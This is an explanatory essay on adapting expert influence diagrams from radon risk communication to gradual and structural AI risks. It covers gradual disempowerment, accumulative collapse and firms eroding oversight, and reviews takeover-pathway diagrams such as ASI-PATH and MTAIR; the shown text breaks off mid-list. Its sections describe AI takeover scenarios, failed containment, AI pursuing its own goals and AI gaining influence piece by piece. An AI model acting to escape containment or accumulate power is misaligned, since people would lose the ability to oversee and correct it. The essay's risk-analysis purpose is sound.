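# Showing gradual and structural AI risks in expert influence diagrams

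## What is an expert influence diagram, and what is it used for?

An influence diagram is a chart of nodes joined by arrows. Each node represents a variable, a decision, or an outcome that somebody cares about, and each arrow shows that one node influences another. In risk communication, which aims to give people the information they need about a hazard, researchers draw such a diagram from what specialists know, such as how radon, a radioactive gas, gets into a house and causes lung cancer. They call the result an expert model. Then they interview members of the public and compare their answers with the diagram to see what people know, what they have never heard of, and what they get wrong.

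Researchers developed the method on hazards with a short physical path from source to injury. Some of the harms that specialists fear from artificial intelligence (AI) have a roughly similar path, with steps one can identify. A system may pursue aims its makers did not intend (misalignment), or a person may use a system to do deliberate harm (misuse). Other harms are harder to trace. People could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without anyone seizing power (gradual disempowerment). Competition between firms could wear down oversight that each of them would rather have kept. This is a structural risk, meaning one that comes from the interaction of many actors. How well a diagram made for radon can represent these harms depends on what its nodes and arrows mean.

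### Nodes and arrows

In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, the decision analyst Ross Shachter explains influence diagrams with small examples, including one about a woman choosing what to do on holiday. Her one decision, the activity, is a rectangle. The weather and the long-range forecast are uncertain quantities, drawn as ovals. Her satisfaction is the outcome, or "value" node, drawn as a rounded rectangle. The meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it enters. The arrow from weather to forecast means that the chance of a good forecast depends on the weather to come. The arrow from forecast to activity means that she will have seen the forecast before she pays her deposit. The arrows from weather and activity to satisfaction mean that those two things determine how pleased she is. Shachter warns against reading the diagram as a flow chart.

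Each uncertain node has a table of probabilities behind it, which gives the chance of each of its values for every combination of values of its "parents", the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The recipe assumes that no path of arrows leads back to its start. It can require far fewer numbers than listing the probability of every combination. Ten yes-or-no quantities have 1,024 possible combinations, so a full list takes 1,023 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. If no quantity has more than two parents, 40 numbers are enough. Risk communicators mostly use the diagram without the numbers.

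Leaving an arrow out of an influence diagram is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for a direct connection, while its absence rules one out. Shachter gives the example of auctions for oil leases. For years, the accepted bidding model omitted the link that would let a company that knew its own bid learn more about a lease's value from its rivals' bids. The mistake went unnoticed in the mathematics until 1971, when three analysts studied bidding patterns that had cost oil companies many millions of dollars on the Gulf Coast. Winning such an auction gives a company reason to suspect that it bid too much, but the old model did not allow for that inference.

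An arrow also doesn't have to mean that one thing causes another. A full fuel tank makes the gauge read full, but a diagram with the arrow running from gauge to tank fits the same probabilities equally well. The direction matters when someone intervenes, because pushing the needle up does not fill the tank. Shachter uses the term "causal network" only for a diagram that stays correct when someone takes control of a node and the arrows into it are removed. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff define arrows in the weaker, predictive sense, so an arrow from age to severe COVID-19 means that knowing a person's age should change one's prediction. That sense is not enough for advice, because a householder about to pay for sealing the basement floor needs the arrow from floor to radon to be causal.

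### Where the form came from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the discipline of breaking a hard choice into options, uncertainties and values. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, a 2006 note in the journal *Decision Analysis*, dates their first use to 1973, when analysts were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The analysts usually used decision trees, which need a separate branch for every sequence of events, but there were too many possible sequences in the region. They developed the diagram to make the trees smaller, with fewer probabilities to estimate, and then noticed that it also helped them talk to experts and policy makers.

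Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out the general form of the influence diagram. Their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the invention to the mid-1970s, while Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor…*, says they introduced it in the late 1970s. Their founding paper was a 1981 technical report that readers had to track down until *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005. Horvitz thought the diagrams worked best for communicating to non-experts. Howard later preferred the name "relevance diagram" for diagrams that contain only uncertainties, because an arrow in them need not mean influence.

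### The radon diagram

Radon was an obvious early case for risk communicators. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls at about the same time, the public was far less concerned about radon, as Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions*.

The gas forms where uranium in rock and soil decays. Air pressure inside a heated house is usually a little lower than in the ground beneath, so the house draws soil gas in through cracks and gaps around pipes. How much radon builds up depends on how fast it enters and how fast fresh air replaces the air indoors. A person's exposure depends on that concentration and on the hours spent breathing it. Radon's decay products lodge in the lungs and irradiate them, and smoking makes the resulting cancer much more likely. Drawn by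 Shachter's conventions, a simplified version has these nodes:

| Node | Kind | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in the soil gas | Uncertain quantity | None (local geology sets it) |
| Cracks, ventilation, hours at home, smoking | Uncertain quantities | None |
| Entry into the house | Uncertain quantity | Soil gas, cracks |
| Concentration before any repair | Uncertain quantity | Entry, ventilation |
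| Test the air? | Decision | None |
| Test result | Uncertain quantity | Decision to test, concentration before repair |
| Repair the house? | Decision | Test result |
| Concentration afterwards | Uncertain quantity | Concentration before repair, decision to repair |
| Exposure | Uncertain quantity | Concentration afterwards, hours at home |
| Lung cancer | Outcome | Exposure, smoking |

The two rectangles represent the householder's decisions, whether to test and whether to repair. Testing doesn't change the concentration of gas in the air, but it informs the decision about repair. Sealing the floor or fitting a fan that vents the soil gas outdoors cuts the gas's path from the ground to the living room. Smoking could be a third decision, since a smoker could quit, and a full decision model would also include the cost of the repair as something to weigh alongside cancer. Concentration appears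 twice because a single node would create a loop from concentration to test to repair and back to concentration.

Radon is easy to diagram this way. Most people's exposure comes from a single source, soil gas, as Bostrom notes. The path from the soil to the lungs is physical, and an engineer could trace it on a drawing of the house. The household that decides what to do also breathes the air, so the diagram needs only one decision-maker. A cheap detector measures the concentration, so nobody has to argue about what "more radon" means. Each node is either a quantity with a unit or a yes-or-no variable.

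Researchers must decide what to include in an expert influence diagram, because the hazard itself doesn't determine this. According to *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, a chapter of the standard handbook on the method, no single expert need have the whole model in mind, and drawing it can be a creative act that forces specialists to think about the structure of their field. Specialists also know a great deal that is of no use to the audience. Under the handbook's rule, researchers settle which decisions the message should inform, and those decisions then guide what goes into the model. A geologist's account of uranium deposits is therefore left out of the radon diagram.

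### The five steps of the mental-models approach

A mental model is the set of beliefs a person uses to explain and predict how a hazard behaves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method of risk communication based on comparing these models with an expert diagram. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), another chapter of the handbook, describes the practice they wanted to replace, in which communicators ask technical experts what people should hear, get the draft approved by staff or a committee, and may end up blaming the audience for missing the point. In their five-step alternative, researchers draw the expert model, hold open interviews, run a survey, draft a message and test it. Other accounts divide the work differently. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, start by asking members of the audience about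 their goals and options before drawing the diagram.

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Models Interviews*, want the diagram substantially complete before the interviews begin, because it guides the topics to cover. But the interviewer should impose as few outside ideas and terms as possible. Granger Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, describes how the Carnegie Mellon group did this. The interviewer opens with "Tell me about radon", then repeats what the person has said ("You said that radon comes in through the basement") and asks for more. The interviewer waits until later to supply a little information and walk the person through exposure and effects. The group first sent out engineering graduate students with tape recorders, but within minutes most of the people they talked to had realised that the student knew about radon and were questioning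 the interviewer instead. The group then hired a public health nurse and trained her to add nothing of her own, like ELIZA, the 1960s computer program that turned its users' statements back into questions.

Granger Morgan reports that new ideas almost stop turning up after about twenty such interviews. That is enough to collect the beliefs in circulation but far too few to measure how common each one is, so researchers use the survey for that. One early interviewee said that radiation leaks out of nuclear power plants, travels along the power lines and drips off onto people. The researchers feared they had a serious problem until later studies showed that hardly anybody else believed it. In contrast, about a third of Americans thought that radon contaminates a house permanently and that nothing can be done about it.

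The belief that radon contamination is permanent is false. Radon lasts for days and the decay products that do the damage last for minutes, so the level falls once the inflow stops. But the belief is a sensible guess for people who have heard about long-lived nuclear waste and pesticides. The EPA did not know that people believed this when it mailed out its first citizen's guide to radon, which urged householders to measure. Granger Morgan points out that someone who thinks a radon problem can't be fixed, and who might one day have to tell a buyer about it, could rationally decide not to measure. The EPA improved the second version of the guide after the Carnegie Mellon group briefed the agency.

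Researchers still have to test the draft, because even good judges of communication are bad at predicting how readers will respond. Granger Morgan gives the example of a manual that three leading experts wrote for chemical plant managers, with 14 sample passages comparing risks in better and worse ways. When his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank the passages, their rankings did not correlate with the manual's predictions. The simplest test is to have people from the intended audience read the draft and say aloud whatever comes into their heads.

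### Coding an interview against the diagram

Comparing a transcript with the expert model means looking for the node or arrow that each statement belongs to. For example, a woman might say that radon comes in through the basement, comes from mining waste, gives you cancer, and never leaves a house once it is in, and that her neighbours could not sell their home because of it.

Her mention of the basement matches the entry node. Cancer also matches a node, but she skipped the nodes for how much radon is in the air and how long a person breathes it, and she left out the decision to test. Her mention of mining waste is an error about the source. Bostrom describes this kind of error as typical of lay thinking, because people often give too much weight to something peripheral to the process. Her remark that radon never leaves contradicts the arrow from repair to the later concentration. A coder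 who only ticked off the nodes she mentioned would give her credit for knowing that houses hold radon but miss her belief that it never leaves, which is the belief most likely to stop her from testing.

The remaining statement, about the neighbours' house, has no node in the diagram. A coder lists such statements separately, and someone must then decide whether each is a mistake, a side issue or something the experts forgot. This one matters because worry about a sale was one of the reasons for not measuring. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff write in Issues in Science and Technology that in such cases researchers should add the missing factor to the expert model and, if necessary, bring in scientists with the expertise they lack. They cite a study in Kenya of a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. The experts had not known that shoppers avoided treated birds for fear of the chemicals,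 so a model of infection alone could not have explained why farmers refused the dip.

The sorting takes judgement, and it can bias a study if the coders treat everything outside the diagram as noise. Bostrom concedes that misconceptions and disagreements are not always easy to tell apart. For example, some people say they can feel a power line's electric and magnetic fields when they walk under it. Very strong fields do produce physical sensations, so the claim might be a disagreement about circumstances. Bostrom classes it as a probable misconception because hardly anyone encounters fields that strong in daily life.

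### Does the method work?

The broadest check is a scoping review from the University of Exeter, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, based on searches from February 2014. The reviewers found over 100 papers that applied the approach. Ninety stopped before the last steps, and only 12 studies designed and evaluated a message. The review's abstract describes all 12 as tests against a control, but its detailed results show a control in only eight. Of the other four, two compared versions of their own message, one compared readers' scores with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and one questioned the same people before and after the message.

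Five of the 12 studies assigned participants at random. One of these, on transplanting animal organs into people, had no outside control. The other four compared the message with other material, and two of them found a gain in knowledge over the control. Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, had students read brochures about indoor radon, and those given a brochure designed by the mental-models approach learned more. A Swiss booklet on mobile phone masts also taught its readers more, though one of its two controls was an unrelated text about an abbey. A German brochure on contraception did no better than an existing one on knowledge, attitudes or intentions. An American video for adolescent girls on sexually transmitted disease did not beat its controls on knowledge either, but six months later girls in the control groups were twice as likely to have such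 a disease. This is the most impressive result in the review, but it came without the gain in knowledge through which the method is supposed to work. The video was also the only one of the 12 messages in that format, so the format may explain part of the effect.

The reviewers give further reasons for caution. The same researchers usually wrote both the message and the questions that tested it, which favours their message when the control lacks the same content. The reviewers counted only four studies that tested people from the intended audience. At least one of the method's originators took part in seven of the 12 studies, although those seven did not report better results than the rest. Studies that found nothing may also have gone unpublished. The reviewers thought the results were good enough to justify a full systematic review but too limited for firm conclusions.

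Each of the 12 studies took one account of the hazard as given and tested whether a message based on it informed people or changed their behavior. None tested the expert diagram itself, so they don't show whether a different diagram of the same hazard would have revealed different gaps in public understanding.

### Emerging technologies

Researchers have since applied the approach beyond radon, to genetically modified crops, nuclear power sources in space, and carbon capture and storage. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, adapt it to public decisions about emerging technologies and discuss four challenges practitioners may face, with strategies for each. Householders can test for radon but can't protect themselves from a launch accident, so the researchers in the space study measured attitudes to the technology instead of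 behaviour. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* endorses that choice for societal technologies in general. In the diagram, the rectangle that held "repair the house?" then holds something like support for a policy, which affects the hazard only through governments and firms.

Experts are also less likely to agree. Even on nuclear power, a technology already decades old, Bostrom cites surveys in which life scientists judged the risks greater than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more danger than those who worked as business consultants. Anyone who draws a single expert model for a newer technology has to choose between such views or find a way to show both. Even if experts agreed on the causes, they might not know the size of the danger. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Thompson, Bostrom notes that a causal account can establish that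 a risk is real without showing how serious it is compared with another real risk. An accurate diagram can use the same kinds of boxes and arrows for two routes to harm even when one is a hundred times more likely than the other.

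## How do gradual and structural AI risks come about?

An influence diagram of gradual disempowerment has to show where human influence comes from and how people could lose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a detailed account of both. It begins with two reasons why economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want today. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people to do the work, pay the taxes and pass on the ideas. The paper treats this dependence as more important than deliberate steering, and as easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

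If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can run the plant without the strikers.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. Kulveit and his co-authors use a cup of coffee to illustrate how spending depends on wages. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew the coffee because customers have money to spend, and customers get that money mainly by working.

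Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other jobs. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. According to the paper, AI will both do the tasks and decide which ones need doing. In that case, as AI does more of the work, wages would fall as a share of income. Households would then have less to spend relative to other buyers, so firms would have less reason to make what households want. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, so people would lose influence over production as well as demand.

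Firms have several reasons to hand work and decisions to AI. A competitor that lets AI decide may act faster and more cheaply. A company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while a skilled worker takes years to train. Employing people also brings the costs of minimum wages, safety rules and social security, and AI has few equivalent costs. Once people expect AI to do a job soon, employers and students stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the replacement more likely.

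Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are now, through investments or payments from the state, but their share of the economy and their say in it keep shrinking. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper plots a simplified model, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for much of the transition to full automation but collapse before it is complete. Wages could therefore be a misleading early measure of human influence.

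Whether relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment is open to dispute. People who own shares in AI companies might live well on the returns even if nobody needed their labour. The paper counters with Beren Millidge's comparison to the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats mostly kept a comfortable living, so the comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

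### Culture

The account of culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas, customs and values compete, and until now they have spread only through people. A good recipe or a way of settling quarrels spreads partly because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideologies also spread, but one that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and read could remove this limit by keeping an idea in circulation regardless of what it does to its human audience.

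The paper gives one real example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies will now act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

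People would have their own reasons to let AI into cultural life. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people don't get enough of from others. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it also miss out on more. And if AI produces new ideas much faster, people have less time to learn to resist the harmful ones, the way they slowly learned to deal with spam.

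Culture would be the hardest of the three domains to diagram because there is no agreed measure of how well a culture serves the people in it. The paper suggests proxies, such as the proportion of widely consumed content that humans created. It also acknowledges a deeper difficulty, that culture shapes what people want. If AI changed people's tastes and then satisfied them, a satisfaction survey would show nothing wrong.

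### The state

Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed states to educate their populations and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

AI could remove each of these dependencies. If AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of tax, a government would lose a reason to look after its citizens' skills and livelihoods. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce its need for loyal police and soldiers, and could help it stop protests before they grew. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to use without help. Governments would adopt these tools because rival states had them, because they were cheaper than officials, and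 because software does not build an independent power base. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from "rentier states", which get more of their revenue from oil or similar sources than from taxes. Such governments can be less attentive to their citizens. The parallel with AI is only partial, because oil states still employ human soldiers and clerks. Norway was also an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a change in revenue doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

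### How a loss in one domain spreads

The paper argues that two healthy domains might not correct a third, even though states regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Power in one domain can be used to gain power in another, for good or bad purposes. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. In the same way, a company that profits from replacing workers can lobby for rules that make replacement easier, then spend the extra profit on more lobbying.

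A measure that reduces one harm can also create a new weakness. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend for their living on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. A diagram would need two arrows out of "redistribution", one showing that it lowers hardship and another showing that it lowers citizens' leverage. A reader who saw only the first would think redistribution had solved the problem.

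Finally, people in all three domains have an incentive to replace human workers with something cheaper or faster. This shared incentive could make the domains decline together even if none of them affected the others.

This account doesn't require a sudden leap in AI capability, a plan by AI systems to seize power, or even misalignment in the usual sense, since every system could do exactly what its owner asked. The gradual process might still take no more than a few decades. Andrew Critch, a researcher quoted in the paper, sees an additional 50 per cent chance that people gradually hand over control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, and he places four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Few other estimates are as high or as precise.

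### Accumulated damage and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down institutions until a triggering event causes a sudden collapse from which civilisation can't recover. This is an existential risk, meaning one that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. On the contrasting decisive hypothesis, existential risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. The standard example is a system told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to make more of them.

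Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a "perfect storm" set in 2040, which is a thought experiment and not a forecast. The scenario is called MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake material has made it hard to know what to believe. Criminals can get into critical networks through household devices, and rival blocs led by the United States and China run separate technologies and currencies.

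Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Riots follow, and people who no longer trust official information won't cooperate with efforts to restore order. Hospitals and communications fail. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In Kasirzadeh's account, it takes the attack, or some other shock, to turn fragility into collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that requires no such event. In their account, people may never be able to name the day it happened, and the economy could be growing at the time. A diagram of Kasirzadeh's route would have a dramatic node near the end, which a reader could easily mistake for the whole cause. Better grid defences would have prevented this particular catastrophe, but the same weakened institutions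 might have failed at the next shock.

The trigger also makes the MISTER story hard to assign to a single route. A cyberattack would count as misuse if people launched it, and several of the earlier disruptions involve criminals or propagandists. Coding the story as only "misuse" or only "gradual" would leave out much of what happens in it.

Reinforcing feedback can also occur in a sudden takeover, so it doesn't neatly separate the two routes. In the paperclip story, Kasirzadeh points out, computing resources make the AI more capable, and greater capability gets it more resources. The difference is that a decisive catastrophe starts from one system with access to almost everything and accelerates in one direction, while an accumulative one starts from many systems, each affecting only part of society, and builds up as their effects combine.

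One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but the connected world recovered from it, so the example leaves open whether a collapse would be permanent.

### Structural risk and the erosion of oversight

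People usually divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, but gradual and structural risks don't fit well into either category. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made this point in their 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* and proposed adding a structural perspective. They argued that talking about accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, where a system malfunctions or a person does something bad. A structural account covers the earlier incentives and surroundings that made that step likely, as well as how AI changes those surroundings.

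A simple case is competition that leads firms to cut oversight. Suppose two firms sell AI services and each pays staff to check what its systems do. The checks cost money and slow the service down. Each firm would most like to drop its checks while its rival keeps them. Its second choice is for both to keep them, its third is for both to drop them, and its last is to be the only one keeping them. Each firm therefore does better by dropping its checks, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms drop their checks and end up worse off than if both had kept them.

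Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that insists on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and that a state that relies on people for defence or regulation could fall behind its rivals. They add that those who resist this pressure will eventually lose their place to those who don't. Through this kind of selection, oversight can shrink across an industry even if no firm changes its policy, because careful firms can lose their customers to less careful ones. A diagram with a single decision box, "keep human oversight?", would miss this.

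The argument depends on how the firms rank the outcomes. If a firm that drops its checks must pay for accidents, or if customers will pay more for work that a person has reviewed, dropping the checks may no longer be the better choice. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that other safety-critical industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to protect the public, and they consider such mechanisms new or missing for AI. A developer that slows down for safety bears the losses alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Competition also gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules, so external checks can weaken along with internal ones.

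Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a disputed example. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Saeri and colleagues warn that self-regulation may fail, citing *Time* magazine's report that the company had abandoned its main safety pledge. In November, signatories to a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers pointed to the February decision.

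The argument for dropping such a promise is that a company pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals and leave the world no safer. This is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma would reason, and the decision fits that model well. But a leading company also puts pressure on its rivals, so it can't treat the race as entirely outside its control. A company might also drop the promise because it wanted the revenue or had come to think the danger was smaller, and its behaviour would look the same from outside. An arrow from "competition" to "weaker commitments" can represent the pressure, but whoever draws the diagram still has to decide whether to give the company its own decision box.

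### Would people let it happen?

In both of the long accounts, things mostly get worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that they contain only reinforcing feedback and leave out the forces that would slow the process or reverse it. People in these scenarios look on while society slides towards catastrophe, which Jedlička finds implausible because disruptive technology has so often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who know how to organise.

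Jedlička's other mechanisms would make several different futures possible. People react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. Some may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others resent being managed by machines. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI may not spread at the same speed or have the same effects in each. A society might even halt or redirect AI because it expects a technological upheaval that hasn't arrived. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

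The scenarios include some counter-forces, so the charge that they have none is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, but their resistance worsens the problem by prompting governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and limits on AI ownership of assets. They expect most of these to be stopgaps, because the more a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Jedlička is right that neither paper gives much attention to unions, parties or political conflict.

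The disagreement is about whether resistance would be strong enough and early enough. Historical revolts had some force because employers and rulers needed the people revolting. Gradual disempowerment would remove that need, so the machine-breakers are weak evidence about its later stages and better evidence about the early ones, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. Even then the record is mixed, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

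An expert model should therefore include resistance, but resistance can either reduce or increase the risk. Protest might lead to a law that protects human oversight, or it might give a government an excuse to automate its police.

### How experts rate these risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can then revise their own. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk could cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

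The experts did this for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and again for one in which they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The average chances they gave of a catastrophic outcome were:

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse) | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
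| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

On average severity, competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 3.49 out of 5, and centralisation of power came just behind at 3.47, so the experts did not treat structural risks as minor compared with misuse and misalignment. The differences in the table are also less certain than they look, because the 95 per cent intervals for competitive dynamics (12.0 to 21.6 per cent) and weapons (15.1 to 27.5 per cent) overlap considerably. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 per cent included centralisation of power.

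Precautions cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about ten percentage points. Some experts may think rules can restrain competition. Even with precautions, the estimate for centralisation of power stayed above 10 per cent, which one participant blamed on "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse" by technical means alone.

Gradual disempowerment was not one of the 24 risks. The closest was probably "loss of human agency and autonomy". The study's online summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines this as people delegating key decisions to AI or AI making decisions that reduce human control. A separate item, "multi-agent risks", covered conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems. The experts gave every listed risk at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with precautions.

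These figures can't be used to rank the routes in a diagram. The study defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so much of its harm would come through the other risks on the list. Adding its probability to that of misalignment would therefore count some catastrophes twice. The five-year limit also excludes most of the effects of a slow process. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic social drift, which could have affected the ratings. Domain experts also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, so the probabilities may be too high for all the risks.

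### What a diagram would have to distinguish

The routes differ in several ways that affect how they can be drawn. Competitive erosion is unlike the others because it makes them more likely and has no catastrophe of its own.

| Route | Main actors | Trigger | Feedback | Time scale | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | One AI system, or several acting together | The bid for control | Reinforcing: resources bring capability, which brings more resources | A short episode | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
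| Misuse | A person, group or state | The attack | Not required | Preparation, then a short attack | Mass harm, perhaps with recovery |
| Gradual disempowerment | Firms, governments and the public | None needed | Reinforcing within and between domains; resistance may counteract it | Years or decades | People can no longer influence outcomes; possibly extinction |
| Accumulative collapse | Many AI systems and institutions | A shock to weakened institutions | Reinforcing: disruptions amplify one another | Slow build-up, fast collapse | Irreversible collapse of civilisation |
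| Competitive erosion of oversight | Rival firms or states | None needed | Reinforcing: each cut adds pressure on rivals; regulation may counteract it | As long as the rivalry lasts | Weaker checks on every other route |

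## How have existing diagrams of AI catastrophe drawn the gradual routes?

Researchers have diagrammed paths to an AI catastrophe since at least 2016, so a new expert model of AI risk can build on existing work. They made the diagrams to plan safety research, map disagreements among experts or estimate a probability, not to prepare for interviews with the public. Anyone who borrowed from these diagrams would also inherit their end nodes and branches, and therefore their treatment of gradual harm.

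### A fault tree for superintelligence

An early example is ASI-PATH, from Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Barrett and Baum drew the diagram to help decision-makers see which events to watch for and where to intervene, and they left room to add probabilities later.

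The main part of ASI-PATH is a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers also use to study nuclear power plant safety. It starts from one bad outcome, the "top event", and branches downwards into the events and conditions that could produce it. An AND gate means that everything directly below it has to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of those things is enough.

The top event here is a catastrophe caused by an ASI, which occurs only if six conditions all hold: self-improving AI can reach superintelligence, somebody builds the first such "seed" AI, attempts to contain it fail, people fail to give it safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

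Barrett and Baum then attached pieces of influence diagram to the tree, with decision boxes for interventions such as review boards for risky research. They considered three kinds of attempt to make an AI's goals safe, five ways each could fail and two times at which it could fail, which gave thirty points where encouraging safety research might help.

None of this detail covers gradual disempowerment. The closest branch is the "soft takeoff", in which AI improves slowly enough for people to intervene, but it still leads to an ASI powerful enough to dominate the world. Competition between AI projects appears in the text as a possible reason for an early launch, but it isn't one of the six conditions.

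Barrett and Baum's diagram would have excluded the gradual route in any case, because they assume for the purposes of their model that it is "not inherently catastrophic for humanity to lose control of its own ...". They call this position contestable and say they are not advocating it. Under this assumption, a future in which people live comfortably but decide nothing could never count as the top event, no matter how many branches the diagram had beneath it.

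In ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" in places where it was unclear whether a failure required several things to go wrong or only one. They suggested giving each reading its own probability. This device could be useful in an expert model of a disputed risk.

### The MTAIR map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) drew a much wider map to show where experts disagree and how one disagreement affects another. It built on a 2019 chart by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the hypotheses behind arguments about AI safety. The arrows in MTAIR's map have the weaker, predictive meaning and need not be causal.

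*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, the seventh post in the project's series, describes the end nodes as points of no return, after which a catastrophe is very likely. The team did not model the catastrophes in detail because they could unfold in too many ways.

There are two groups of them. In the first, a single AI project or a coalition gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to neutralise any opposition, and uses it disastrously. In the second, which the team calls "loss of control", nobody gains such an advantage. AI systems acquire influence a little at a time and in many places, with three possible outcomes:

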